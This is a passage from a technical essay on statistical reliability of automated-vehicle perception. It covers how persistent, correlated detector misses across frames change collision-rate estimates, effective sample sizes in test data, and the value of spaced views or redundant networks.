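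| What counts as an error | Errors per hour | Collisions per hour | Mean time between collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each missed frame | 12.1 | 2.4 | 25 minutes |
| Each miss | 2.1 | 0.43 | 2.3 hours |
| Each miss that lasts long enough, if one of the three did | 0.7 | 0.14 | 7 hours |

The first two rows differ by a factor of 5.7, the average length of a miss in frames. If misses averaged 50 frames, as some did in the Lyft measurements described earlier, the factor would be 50. The factor also depends on the lidar's sweep rate. At ten sweeps a second instead of five, the same three misses would fill 34 frames and double the calculated collision rate.

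Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that their error rate ignores how long a miss lasts, because they treat every frame as an entirely new situation. In their example, 1,000 frames contain either one miss lasting 500 frames or 100 misses lasting five frames each. The error rate is 0.5 in both cases, although the two would differ greatly in practice. Oboril and colleagues planned to include duration in later work.

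They did take duration into account for false alarms. A false alarm that makes the car brake is dangerous mainly because the vehicle behind may hit the car. At 130 km/h, a one-second false alarm causes a severe crash only if that vehicle is less than 20 metres away. They concluded that false alarms would have to last more than a second to matter on these motorways, and left them out. But they counted a miss in a dangerous situation as a collision after one frame, or a fifth of a second, even though hardly any car would crash because its lidar lost the vehicle ahead for that long.

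Multiplying the rate of misses by 0.199, the probability that a dangerous situation exists at a given moment, underestimates the failure rate, because a miss can also begin in a safe situation and last into a dangerous one. Figures that Popov and colleagues took from the same drone footage imply that a dangerous situation begins about every 22 seconds. The three severe misses averaged 1.1 seconds, so each had roughly a 5% chance of lasting into a new dangerous situation. This raises the probability that a miss overlaps with a dangerous situation from 0.199 to about 0.25. The correction is larger for longer misses.

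A second problem probably makes the result too optimistic, because the calculation seems to discount twice for the time when no vehicle is nearby. A miss on the Lyft recordings counted as severe only if the object was close enough to hit. The motorway figure of 0.199 then reduces the result by another four fifths, partly to account for the time when no vehicle is close ahead. The model should instead use the probability that the situation is dangerous given that a vehicle is close and the detector has missed it, which must be higher than 0.199.

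However errors are counted, the detector is several orders of magnitude short of a human driver. The ambiguity matters more when the model is used in reverse, to set a requirement. For a million hours between collisions, the paper sets a limit of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ errors an hour. This allows a supplier one severe miss in 1.1 million hours if errors are missed frames and misses have the observed length, but one in 200,000 hours if errors are separate misses.

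### Does the length of a miss matter?

Popov and colleagues built a more detailed model and found, surprisingly, that the length of a miss had almost no effect on safety.

In the model by Popov and colleagues, a car alternates between normal driving and hazards, again defined by a possible collision within five seconds. The car recognises most hazards at once but overlooks a few. An overlooked hazard can cause an accident, be recognised late, or pass harmlessly by itself. Late recognition may still be followed by an accident, because the car may have too little room left to brake. The model also includes a state for false alarms. They then calculated the probability that the car has an accident within 9,100 hours of driving, a little over a year without a break.

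At 100 to 130 km/h, hazards in the drone footage lasted 4.2 seconds on average, with 18 seconds between the end of one and the start of the next, or about 160 hazards an hour. (The paper's rate of 197.4 an hour counts only hazard-free driving time.) The probability of an accident was almost 2% when the car overlooked one hazard in 10,000, and 8% when it overlooked five in 10,000. Varying the average time a hazard stayed overlooked by a factor of four gave three curves that were indistinguishable in the plot, and a further tenfold increase had no visible effect either. Popov and colleagues concluded that engineers need only a rough estimate of this time.

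A calculation by hand shows where the result comes from. For every overlooked hazard, the model takes fixed probabilities as inputs. With the lowest values in the paper, the car has an accident directly with probability $10^{-5}$. It recognises the hazard late with probability 0.99 and then has an accident with probability $10^{-4}$. In total,

$$P(\text{accident} \mid \text{overlooked}) = 10^{-5} + 0.99 \times 10^{-4} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-4}$$

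and the accident rate is

$$160 \times 10^{-4} \times 1.1 \times 10^{-4} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-6} \text{ per hour}$$

Over 9,100 hours this gives a probability of 1.6%, or 7.7% if the car overlooks hazards five times as often. Both are close to the published results. Neither calculation uses the length of a miss, so a car that overlooks a hazard for 0.8 seconds has the same calculated chance of an accident as one that overlooks it for half a minute.

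In the model, the duration of a miss matters only because the next hazard can't begin until the current one has ended. Longer misses leave slightly less time for new hazards, which makes the modelled car about one thousandth of a percent safer. The insensitivity to duration is therefore an assumption of the model and isn't evidence about real cars.

Suppose instead that an overlooked hazard becomes dangerous only if the miss lasts longer than the time the car has to react. For the exponential distribution that Popov and colleagues assumed, the share of misses longer than $w$ seconds is $e^{-w/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the mean. With the three mean durations in the paper, this gives:

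| Mean length of a miss | Misses longer than 1 second | Misses longer than 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 29% | 2.4% |
| 1.6 s | 54% | 15% |
| 3.2 s | 73% | 39% |

If the car has three seconds to react, making misses four times as long makes dangerous ones, those that outlast the reaction time, about 17 times as common. If it has one second, they become two and a half times as common. The effect would shrink further if misses were much longer than the reaction time, because nearly all of them would already be dangerous. That may be true of the Lyft measurements. If they were recorded at 5 frames a second, as seems likely, the three means are really 4, 8 and 16 seconds, and between 47% and 83% of misses last more than three seconds. Duration could then matter little for that detector because its misses were already too long.

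Popov and colleagues also had no data on the accident probabilities, so they varied them within a range they considered plausible. In their model, about one overlooked hazard in 9,000 ends in an accident, whereas Oboril and colleagues count every frame of a severe miss in a dangerous situation as a collision. Oboril and Buerkle worked on both papers, which appeared in the same year and used the same motorway footage, so the gap of four orders of magnitude seems to reflect how little anyone knew about the chance that a miss causes an accident. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that the hazards a car overlooks may differ in kind and duration from the ones it recognises, but they did not explore this.

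### Letting the simulated car drive

A simulation can supply the missing step because it produces collisions as a result instead of taking them as an input. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers connected Baidu's Apollo software to a driving simulator. They replaced Apollo's perception with the true positions of other road users, but made objects disappear and reappear at random according to a two-state Markov chain. They varied the share of time an object was visible to Apollo from 0 to 100%, and the average time before a change from almost zero to ten seconds. These settings were independent, so the same detection rate could come with short or long gaps.

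The simulated car approached a slower vehicle on a straight road and followed it to a red light. The slower vehicle averaged 7, 10 or 15 metres per second, depending on the test, and each combination of settings was tested at least 30 times.

The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more than the detection rate, which made no difference above about 75%. The car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps were short. This is hard to reconcile with a model that ignores how long a miss lasts. It is also evidence against treating every missed frame as a failure, because the car avoided collisions despite missing many frames.

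These tests used invented errors rather than real detector errors, and the results apply to one version of Apollo in one kind of traffic. Still, they show that how long an error lasts can matter a great deal when a planner acts on the detections. Repeating such tests with measured miss durations would show how the probability of a collision depends on the length of the miss, which both accident models lack.

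The simulations also produced failures that could not be predicted from a perception error rate. When a pedestrian stood in the middle of the road, the car failed even with little or no error in her perceived position, which the researchers attributed to a weakness in Apollo's planning. The hourly rate needs a separate term for such failures.

### When short errors do more harm

In another test from the same study, designed to imitate the crash in Tempe, frequent short errors were the problem. A pedestrian crossed the road in front of the car, and Apollo received a perfect detection of her in every frame. But each frame had a set probability that the simulation would break the link to her earlier detections, making her appear to be a new object. As this probability approached 50%, Apollo could no longer estimate her speed. It didn't predict that she would walk into the car's path, and it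 didn't brake.

The vehicle in the earlier tests was always directly ahead, so a single detection was enough to show that it was in the way. The pedestrian started outside the car's path, and only her movement showed that she would enter it. A tracker needs several linked detections in a row to measure movement.

The general formula still works if failure is defined to match what the car needs. Suppose the car needs five good frames in a row within a ten-frame window, and half of all frames are good. The table compares independent frames with frames in which good and bad spells last ten frames on average.

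| | Independent frames | Long good and bad spells |
|---|---|---|
| No good frame in ten | 1 in 1,024 | 19% |
| No five good frames in a row | 89% | 51% |

Persistence makes the car far more likely to get no good frame at all, but also more likely to get five good frames in a row, because good frames cluster too. Half of all frames being bad is an extreme case, and the comparison would look different for a detector that is right 90% of the time. Still, an engineer has to know what the tracker and planner need before deciding which error patterns are dangerous, and a miss in every frame is only the simplest of those patterns.

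The same thing happens in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021), which presents a method for checking whether a whole vehicle meets its requirements. The method starts from a confusion matrix, a table of how often a classifier gives each label to each kind of object. In the paper's example, a car drives along a road of 65 cells and must stop just before a pavement if a pedestrian is there. At every time step, the car receives a label for what is on the pavement and adjusts its speed by at most one unit. A pedestrian is labelled correctly with probability 10/15, as "other object" with probability 2/15, and as "empty" with probability 3/15.

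From this, Badithela and colleagues build a Markov chain for the car's position and speed, and software then calculates the probability that the car stops in the right place. The chain tracks only the car's movement and doesn't carry perception errors from one frame to the next. It draws a new label from the confusion matrix at every step, and the probability of a whole approach is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so frame errors are independent by construction. Badithela and colleagues prove that the chain gives the right answer under this definition of the probability, but the proof doesn't test the definition.

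When the car starts at its top speed of ten cells per step, it must slow down at every step to stop in time. It does so if the label is "pedestrian" or "other object" in each of the first nine steps and "pedestrian" in the last:

$$\left(\tfrac{12}{15}\right)^9 \times \tfrac{10}{15} \approx 0.089$$

(The paper gives 0.895, which is ten times too high.) If the classifier instead kept its first label for the whole approach, the car would stop 67% of the time, whenever that label was "pedestrian". In this example, assuming independence makes the car look much worse than it would be with persistent errors, because the car needs an unbroken series of suitable labels to succeed.

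For a car that starts slowly, persistent errors make failure more likely. Such a car fails only if it speeds up, which requires several "empty" labels in a row, and Badithela and colleagues note that this is unlikely. Five such labels in a row would occur in one of 3,125 series if steps are independent, but in one of five if the first label persists.

*Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2023), by the same researchers, uses separate confusion matrices for different distances. This is more realistic, because distant pedestrians are harder to recognise, but like sorting encounters into day and night, it doesn't remove the correlation between frames at the same distance. To represent persistence, the chain's state would have to include the previous label. That takes little extra mathematics, but it requires data on how often each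 label repeats or changes to each of the others, which a confusion matrix doesn't contain.

### What counts as a demand

Safety engineers also use another measure, the probability of failure per demand. A demand is an occasion on which a safety function has to work. For an airbag it is a crash, and an airbag that fails in one crash out of 1,000 has a failure probability of 0.001 per demand, whether its owner crashes once in a lifetime or every year. The two measures are related by

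$$\text{failures per hour} = \text{demands per hour} \times \text{failures per demand}$$

A demand on a detector could mean a frame, a decision, a hazard, an encounter or a whole trip, whereas the meaning is clear for an airbag. The table shows the acceptable failure rate per demand under each definition if the target is one failure in a million hours.

| Demand | Demands per hour | Acceptable failures |
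|---|---|---|
| One frame, at 10 frames a second | 36,000 | 1 in 36 billion |
| One motorway hazard (Popov and colleagues) | 160 | 1 in 160 million |
| One encounter in the example above | 20 | 1 in 20 million |
| One trip of half an hour | 2 | 1 in 2 million |

All four rows describe the same hourly rate, so no definition is stricter than another as long as the failure probability refers to the same kind of demand. However, many demands per hour can turn a tiny failure probability into a high hourly rate. One test by Popov and colleagues assumed that one in a million correctly recognised hazards still leads to an accident. At 160 hazards an hour, that means an accident about every 6,200 hours, about 20 times the rate for human drivers on German motorways in the comparison by Oboril and colleagues.

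Lala (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, a talk on safety benchmarks for perception, treats each safety-critical decision as one demand, such as deciding whether an object on the road is a person or a plastic bag that the car can drive through. He assumes ten such decisions an hour in good conditions and 100 in difficult ones, such as city traffic at night or in the rain. US traffic causes about $5.5 \times 10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of driving, so to match human drivers, perception may wrongly dismiss a person in at most $5.5 \times 10^{-8}$ of decisions in good conditions and $5.5 \times 10^{-9}$ in difficult ones. Lala puts an excellent miss rate for most machine learning algorithms at 0.01% to 0.1%, which is between 1,800 and 180,000 times too high.

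Lala acknowledges that the number of decisions is a guess. In his notes, he suggests that drivers in difficult conditions probably make a critical decision every few seconds. At one every four seconds, the limit would be nine times stricter than his figure for difficult conditions. He also attributes all deaths to failures of perception, which makes the limit too lenient, because if people cause only some of their fatal crashes by failing to see something, a machine has to match a lower number. He in effect treats every wrongly dismissed person as a death, which makes the limit too strict.

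The two rates in Lala's comparison may not refer to the same thing. Test results for machine learning algorithms are usually per image, whereas a driver deciding about a plastic bag looks at it for a second or more. If each decision rests on ten frames and one detection is enough, the per-frame miss rate that meets the limit of $5.5 \times 10^{-9}$ depends almost entirely on how persistent misses are. The detector could miss 15% of frames if misses were independent, but only one in 24 million if they came in runs with a 0.2 probability of recovery at each frame. Existing detectors may therefore already meet Lala's benchmark or fall far short of it, depending on how persistent their misses are.

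A related error is to measure the failure rate on one set of demands and multiply it by the number of demands in another. Suppose a car passes 200 pedestrians an hour, of whom 20 step into the road. The detector misses 1% of those 20 for the whole critical window, because they appear suddenly, but only 0.1% of the 180 who stay on the pavement. Across all 200, it misses 0.19%. If an engineer multiplies this average by the 20 pedestrians who step out, the result is 0.038 failures an hour, but the true rate is 1% of 20, or 0.2. The estimate is about five times too low because the average includes the pedestrians on the pavement, whom the detector misses less often.

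An encounter may contain many demands or none. A car may follow the same truck for an hour, and it would make little sense to treat that hour as one critical window in which a single detection is enough. At ten frames a second, with a miss rate of 1% and a recovery probability of 0.2, the detector would lose the truck about 72 times, about ten of them for at least a second. Most of these losses are harmless because the truck keeps going. A demand arises when the truck brakes hard. If it does so twice an hour and the car has one second to notice, the detector misses the truck throughout that second about 0.0027 times an hour, or about once in 370 hours of following.

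## How much evidence is a million test frames?

Suppose a supplier tests a pedestrian detector on a million labelled frames and reports a miss rate of 10%. The frames come from 2,000 tracks, where a track is the series of frames that show one labelled object. Each track has 500 frames, so at ten frames a second each pedestrian is in view for 50 seconds.

A pollster who asks 2,000 people the same question 500 times each collects a million answers but has still polled only 2,000 people. Frames of one pedestrian vary more than one person's repeated answers, because the pedestrian moves and the car gets closer. Each pedestrian's track is therefore worth more than one independent frame, by an amount that depends on how strongly its frames are correlated.

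### The design effect

Correlation multiplies the variance of the measured miss rate by the design effect. With $m$ frames per track and an intraclass correlation of $\rho$ between any two frames of the same object, this is

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

The 1 is a frame's own contribution to the variance, and each of the other $m-1$ frames in the track adds $\rho$. Dividing the number of frames by $D$ gives the effective number of frames, which is how many independent frames would measure the miss rate equally precisely. For $\rho = 0.3$,

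$$D = 1 + 499 \times 0.3 = 150.7, \qquad \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{150.7} \approx 6{,}600$$

If the frames were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would run from 9.94% to 10.06%. The correct interval is about 12 times as wide, from 9.3% to 10.7%, which is what a much smaller test with independent frames would give. That may still be precise enough for comparing detectors.

Labelling more frames of the same objects hardly helps:

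| Tracks | Frames per track | Labelled frames | Effective frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 5,400 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 1,000,000 | 6,600 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 270,000 |

Ten well-spaced frames from each of the 2,000 tracks contain four fifths of the information in the full set but need 2% of the labels. A million labels spread over 100,000 short tracks provide 40 times as much information as a million spread over 2,000 long ones.

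An engineer can estimate $\rho$ from how much the miss rate varies between tracks. For 500-frame tracks with an average miss rate of 10%, the standard deviation of the miss rate between tracks would be 1.3 percentage points if frames were independent and 16.5 points if $\rho = 0.3$.

The formula treats any two frames of a track as equally correlated, which is right if objects differ in difficulty. If misses come in runs, the correlation fades as frames get further apart. For the Markov chain with a recovery probability of 0.2, the design effect of a 500-frame track is only about 8, and the million frames are equivalent to 126,000 independent ones.

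### A test with no failures

Now suppose the detector misses nothing in the million frames. If each of $N$ independent trials fails with probability $q$, all of them succeed with probability $(1-q)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure probability that the test can't exclude with 95% confidence:

$$q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

This is the rule of three. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) derives the same factor for fatal accidents per kilometre. The factor rises from 3 at 95% confidence to 9.2 at 99.99%.

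The upper bound on the miss rate is 3 in a million if each frame counts as a trial, but 3 in 2,000, or 500 times higher, if each track does. The higher bound is the safe one because the detector could be unable to find 0.15% of all pedestrians, and a random sample of 2,000 would still contain none of them about one time in 20. Its miss rate would then be at least 0.15%, however many frames of the other pedestrians the team had labelled.

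The 6,600 effective frames can't serve as a compromise here. Without any misses, the miss rate doesn't vary between tracks, so the engineer can't estimate $\rho$ from this test. They would have to borrow a value from another test, and rare failures may persist longer than common ones.

At 20 encounters an hour, the bound of 3 in 2,000 on the failure probability per track allows up to 0.03 failures an hour, or one every 33 hours. To support a target of one failure in ten million hours by testing alone, the supplier would need 600 million tracks without a failure.

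### Tracks from the same drive

Tracks aren't necessarily independent either. Pedestrians whom a car passes on the same wet evening share the rain, the darkness and the dirt on the lens. Suppose the 2,000 tracks come from 40 drives with 50 tracks each, and that two frames from different tracks of the same drive have a correlation of just 0.05. Each frame now has 499 partners in its own track and another 24,500 in the rest of the drive:

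$$D = 1 + 499 \times 0.3 + 24{,}500 \times 0.05 \approx 1{,}376$$

The million frames then provide about as much evidence as 730 independent ones. The correlation between tracks is weak, but it affects so many pairs of frames that it reduces the effective sample size more than the strong correlation within each track does.

An engineer can resample the data to find the level at which the dependence ends. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) did this for video models that had to choose which of eleven short clips continued a given clip. The test had 27,000 trials from 704 videos of household tasks, and the best model was right in 73.6% of the trials. To calculate a confidence interval, the researchers drew 704 videos at random, allowing repeats, and recomputed the accuracy from all the trials in those videos. They did this 10,000 times and took the range of the middle 95% of the results. They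 then repeated the procedure with units smaller and larger than a video.

| Resampled unit | Number of units | 95% interval for the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | 27,000 | ± 0.53 points |
| Continuous stretch of activity | 4,425 | ± 0.78 points |
| Video | 704 | ± 1.12 points |
| Person in the video | 352 | ± 1.19 points |

The interval doubles when the unit changes from trials to videos and hardly grows with larger units, so the video is a large enough unit. The squared ratio of the video interval to the trial interval gives a design effect of 4.5, which means the 27,000 trials carry about as much information as 6,000 independent ones. Another detector had a design effect of only 1.2 on the same trials, so a design effect measured for one detector can't be applied to another, even on identical recordings.

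Detection benchmarks have begun to use this method. *RipBench* (Dumitriu, Ralhan and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors of dangerous beach currents on 9,559 frames from 71 videos. It resamples the videos because a model tends to succeed or fail on a whole video.

Resampling needs a reasonable number of units, and safety tests often have few in the conditions that matter most. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of lidar detection, divides the nuScenes validation data by scene because frames from one scene share objects, weather and road. It cites ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, which lists nearly identical frames in training and test data as a lack of independence. The study's test data contains only 9 to 12 scenes with rain. Ten such scenes have about 400 labelled frames, but a detector with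 no failures in any of the ten could still fail in a quarter of all rainy scenes.

If every recording comes from one city, the sample size for cities is one, so no calculation on those recordings can show how much the miss rate would change in another city.

### Why the effective number is no exponent

Replacing $n$ in $p^n$ with the effective number of frames seems to fix the argument from repeated frames, at least in the Markov example. The pedestrian near the van is in view for ten frames. With a miss rate of 10% and a recovery probability of 0.2, those ten frames are worth 1.96 independent ones. The chance of missing the pedestrian in all ten is then $0.1^{1.96}$, or 1 in 91, which is close to the correct value of 1 in 75.

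The agreement is a coincidence, because it disappears with other window lengths and other causes of persistence:

| Model (10% miss rate) | Frames | Effective frames | Shortcut | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses in runs | 10 | 2.0 | 1 in 91 | 1 in 75 |
| Misses in runs | 50 | 6.8 | 1 in 6.1 million | 1 in 560,000 |
| Misses in runs | 100 | 13.0 | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 39 billion |
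| Difficulty varies | 100 | 4.8 | 1 in 64,000 | 1 in 6.2 million |
| 2% never found | 10 | 3.8 | 1 in 5,900 | 1 in 50 |

The shortcut also fails in the ten-frame Markov example if the miss rate is 1% instead of 10%. It then gives 1 in 5,100, but the correct value is 1 in 745.

The design effect depends only on how pairs of frames are related. That is enough to calculate the error bar of an average, but the probability of ten misses in a row depends on how all ten frames are related. The shortcut can err in either direction, and in the last row it is too optimistic by a factor of more than 100.

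### Checking recorded data

Instead of assuming a model, an engineer can look for persistence in labelled sequences. The simplest check is to calculate the repeat miss rate not only for the next frame but also for 5, 10 or 50 frames after a miss. The four models give:

| Gap in frames | Independent | Difficulty varies | Misses in runs | 2% never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 28% | 80% | 27% |
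| 5 | 10% | 28% | 36% | 27% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 17% | 27% |
| 50 | 10% | 28% | 10% | 27% |

A curve that falls to the overall miss rate indicates that misses come in runs, and one that levels off above it indicates that some objects are harder than others. The check can't distinguish the second column from the fourth, although ten misses in a row are about 50 times as likely in the fourth. Subtracting each track's own miss rate first, a routine step in time-series analysis, can also hide differences in difficulty entirely.

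The lengths of miss runs separate those two cases better. Independent misses and Markov chains both give a geometric distribution, in which a constant share of runs continues for another frame, so a good fit indicates independence only if that share matches the miss rate. The main mistake to avoid is leaving out unfinished runs. If the detector never finds an object, the miss run lasts for the whole track, and an analyst who counts only runs that end in a detection will discard that object. The gaps that Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados studied, for example, had a detection on both sides by definition.

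Another check is to shuffle the frames within each track and see whether the longest run of misses gets shorter. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 5 of 50 frames, all in a row. A random shuffle would put all five misses in a row only about once in 46,000 times, so the order clearly matters. But if the detector misses her in all 50 frames, every shuffle looks the same as the original. To detect differences between objects, the engineer has to shuffle frames across tracks as well, preferably among objects at similar distances, since distant objects are harder to detect.

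Resampling whole tracks or drives gives realistic error bars, but it only reuses recorded data. If the test contains no failures, no resample will contain any either, and the interval will run from zero to zero. The rule of three works better in that case.

All four checks are weakest against a small share of objects that the detector never finds. If the detector never finds one object in 1,000 and all other misses are independent, the repeat miss rate rises from 10% to 10.8%, which is easy to dismiss as noise. But the probability of missing an object in all ten frames rises from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 1,000. A test with 2,000 tracks would contain two such objects on average, but none about 14% of the time. The best precaution is probably to sort the tracks by miss rate and have someone inspect all those near the top. This won't help if the labels came from a similar detector, because an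 object that both detectors overlook never becomes a track.

### What published calculations assume

Calculations of how much testing an automated vehicle needs usually assume independent trials, but they differ in what they count as a trial. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate how many labelled frames it would take to show that a car's perception is safer than a human driver's. Because consecutive frames are strongly correlated, they count one frame for every 1 to 10 metres driven. They argue that frames ten metres apart have little correlation, but call this an ad hoc assumption. They estimate that between 1.5 trillion and 23,000 trillion frames are needed. Labelling the lower number would cost €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's gross domestic product in 2019.

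Ten metres between frames may be enough for a pedestrian who appears suddenly, but a car approaching a stationary truck from 100 metres away would still collect ten frames of the same truck. The spacing affects only the labelling. Even the lower estimate implies 15 billion kilometres of driving, whether the team labels one frame per metre or one per kilometre.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, treat each mile as an independent trial with the same probability of a fatal accident. They say this assumption "may not really hold" but consider it an acceptable approximation in many practical cases. A RAND Corporation study made the same assumption. Human drivers have about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, and the study calculated, in line with the rule of three, that a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a fatality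 to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe.

Zhao and colleagues also account for what the assessor believed before the test. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which means using whichever prior distribution gives the least confidence among all those that fit the assessor's stated beliefs. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the vehicles are 100 times safer than humans needs 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

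They also calculate what happens when the fleet moves to another city after those 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the vehicles will be no less safe there, the fleet needs no more testing. At 99% certainty, it needs another 19 million miles without a fatality, and at 80% it needs 170 million, more than the first city required. The same calculation would apply to a detector tested in one city and sold in another.

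For neural networks, a trial can be a single image. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) gave camera images as an example of the demands on a network and assumed that the outcomes were independent. They expected dependence to have a negligible effect when failures are rare or absent, but called for further study. If consecutive video frames counted as independent trials, 50 minutes of video at ten frames a second without an error would support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the network fails on fewer than one image in 10,000.

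Two later papers found that the effect can be very large. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models successive tests with the same kind of two-state Markov chain as in the example above, but lets the assessor be unsure whether the tests are correlated. After 100,000 tests without a failure, assuming independence gives a 99% upper bound of 4.7 in 100,000 on the failure probability. If the assessor assigns a prior probability of only 0.35% to the tests being positively correlated, the bound rises to 1 in 10.

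This happens because the tests may be perfectly correlated, in which case the outcome of the first test determines all the others. A system that fails 10% of the time then has a 90% chance of passing every test, however many there are. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives a similar example in which a system that misses a target of 1 failure in 10,000 can pass any number of tests with a probability of up to 0.9999. More successful tests rule out most other explanations for a clean record but not perfect correlation, so the assessor's worst-case confidence rises at first and then falls towards zero.

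These are the most pessimistic conclusions consistent with the assessor's beliefs, and few engineers would believe that results are perfectly correlated across a whole test programme. But within a single encounter, if the detector never finds a pedestrian, its errors from frame to frame are perfectly correlated. The Markov chain links each test only to the one before it, so it can't represent bad weather that recurs on certain routes or at certain times of year.

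Salako and Zhao found that assuming independence does much less harm if the software may plausibly contain no faults, as with a simple shutdown system in a nuclear plant. They don't expect automated vehicles, which rely on machine learning, to be free of faults. For such systems, a few isolated failures during testing can eventually support more confidence than a perfect record, because perfectly correlated tests would either all succeed or all fail. But the test must be much longer, since each failure greatly increases the number of successes needed afterwards.

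## What makes repeated looks more independent?

Engineers can respond to persistent errors by collecting evidence that is less likely to repeat them, for example from another viewpoint or sensor. They can also keep the evidence they have and stop the software from treating repeated results as independent. Only new evidence can reveal a pedestrian whom the detector would otherwise miss for the whole encounter. But the second approach can keep the car from losing track of a pedestrian it has already detected, or from braking for an object that isn't there because the same false alarm occurred ten times.

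### Waiting for a different view

The simplest way to make frames less alike is to leave more time between them. In the earlier Markov example, with a 10% miss rate and a recovery probability of 0.2, the detector misses a missed object again 80% of the time in the next frame, but only 36% of the time five frames later. At 10 frames a second, this gives:

| Frames used | Time from first to last | Object missed in all of them |
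|---|---|---|
| First and sixth | 0.5 s | 1 in 28 |
| 10 in a row | 0.9 s | 1 in 75 |
| 10, taking every fifth | 4.5 s | 1 in 108,000 |
| All 46 | 4.5 s | 1 in 230,000 |

The large improvement in the third row comes from watching for 4.5 seconds, not from skipping frames. A car at 50 km/h covers 62 metres in that time. Spacing is useful when the computer can process only a limited number of frames, because the ten spaced frames do almost as well as all 46. If misses occur because some objects are harder to detect than others, spacing makes no difference. With the beta distribution used earlier, the detector misses one object in 2,600 in all ten frames, whether those frames span one second or ten.

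Real data also suggest that a system can skip many looks with little loss in tracking performance. Motro and Ghosh ran a simple lidar detector on only a third of the scene in each sweep, using the tracker to select which third. This made the detector more than twice as fast and lowered the tracking score only from 74.7 to 72.4 out of 100. The loss was small partly because the tracker selected the areas that mattered most.

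Moving the sensor can do more than waiting, because an object that is hard to recognise from one side may be easy from another. Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, describe a planner for an indoor robot that looks for doors and signs. A robot that stands still in front of a door gets almost the same image each time, so after a handful of images it learns nothing new. The planner therefore gives each look a weight, $\alpha$, that grows with the distance $d$ from the nearest earlier viewpoint. In the simpler of two versions, the probability that the door is real changes as follows:

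$$P_{\text{new}} = \left(\alpha\,\frac{P(z \mid \text{door})}{P(z)} + 1 - \alpha\right)P_{\text{old}}, \qquad \alpha = \min\!\left(\frac{d}{3\text{ m}},\,1\right)$$

Here $z$ is the detector's confidence score. Suppose a detection independent of earlier ones would raise the probability from 50% to 90%. A new detection has that full effect if the robot has moved at least 3 metres. It raises the probability to 70% if the robot has moved 1.5 metres, and leaves the probability at 50% if the robot hasn't moved. The other version learns from example images how quickly the correlation fades with distance. In both versions, the planner weighs the extra distance against the penalty for a wrong decision.

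Velez and colleagues tested the learned version in a simulation with two signs and two objects that could be mistaken for signs. They compared it with a planner that treated every look as independent and with one that always went to the most informative viewpoint, however far away.

| Planner | Accepted signs that were real | Real signs accepted | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows for correlation | 93% | 72% | 33.8 m |
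| Assumes independence | 54% | 43% | 23.3 m |
| Ignores distance | 23% | 28% | 66.7 m |

The planner that assumed its looks were independent took several from nearly the same place, its confidence rose too high, and it moved on too early. Better results required a 45% longer path.

The comparison somewhat favors the new planner. The simulation generated detections from the learned model of the detector, so the planner's assumptions about the detector were correct by design. The planner that assumed independence was also limited to a coarse grid of positions. With one sign and one decoy, the new planner's advantage almost vanished, as 24% of the signs it accepted were real, against 20% for the other planner. In a simulation with four doors, the simpler version found more doors than the planner that assumed independence, but also accepted more false ones.

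A car has less freedom than this robot because it can't circle a pedestrian before deciding whether to brake. When estimating the cost of testing, Gottschalk and colleagues assumed that frames have to be ten metres apart to be nearly independent. On that assumption, the car in the one-second encounter gets two such frames, the second after 0.7 seconds, with about four metres left. Driving more slowly helps more than waiting, because it shortens the stopping distance and leaves more of the approach for looking.

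### Other networks and other sensors

A second network or sensor can provide another result without delay. Whether it helps depends on how often both fail on the same object.

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on simple image classification tasks and calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the networks fail independently and 1 if they fail on exactly the same images. When both networks learned from the same examples, the correlation was 0.71 for handwritten letters and about 0.74 for small photographs of animals and vehicles. Training them on separate examples lowered it to 0.58 and 0.65. Using a different architecture or different starting values made hardly any difference, so a supplier who trains a second type of network on the same recordings may gain very little independence.

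The networks' errors may be correlated because some images are hard for any network. To allow for this, the researchers sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were about them. If difficulty alone caused the correlation, and the groups captured that difficulty, errors within a group should have been independent. But the correlation was at least 0.23 in the most uncertain groups and higher in the others.

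They then tried to train the networks to fail on different images. Whenever one network got an image wrong, the training penalised the other for leaning towards the same wrong answer. With a very strong penalty, the correlation for letters fell below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%. A mild penalty reduced the correlation only to about 0.5, but it raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%.

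Adding more networks of the same kind brought little further benefit. Five separately trained networks were each right on about 91% of letters. All five were wrong on one image in 25, compared with the one in 170,000 expected if they failed independently.

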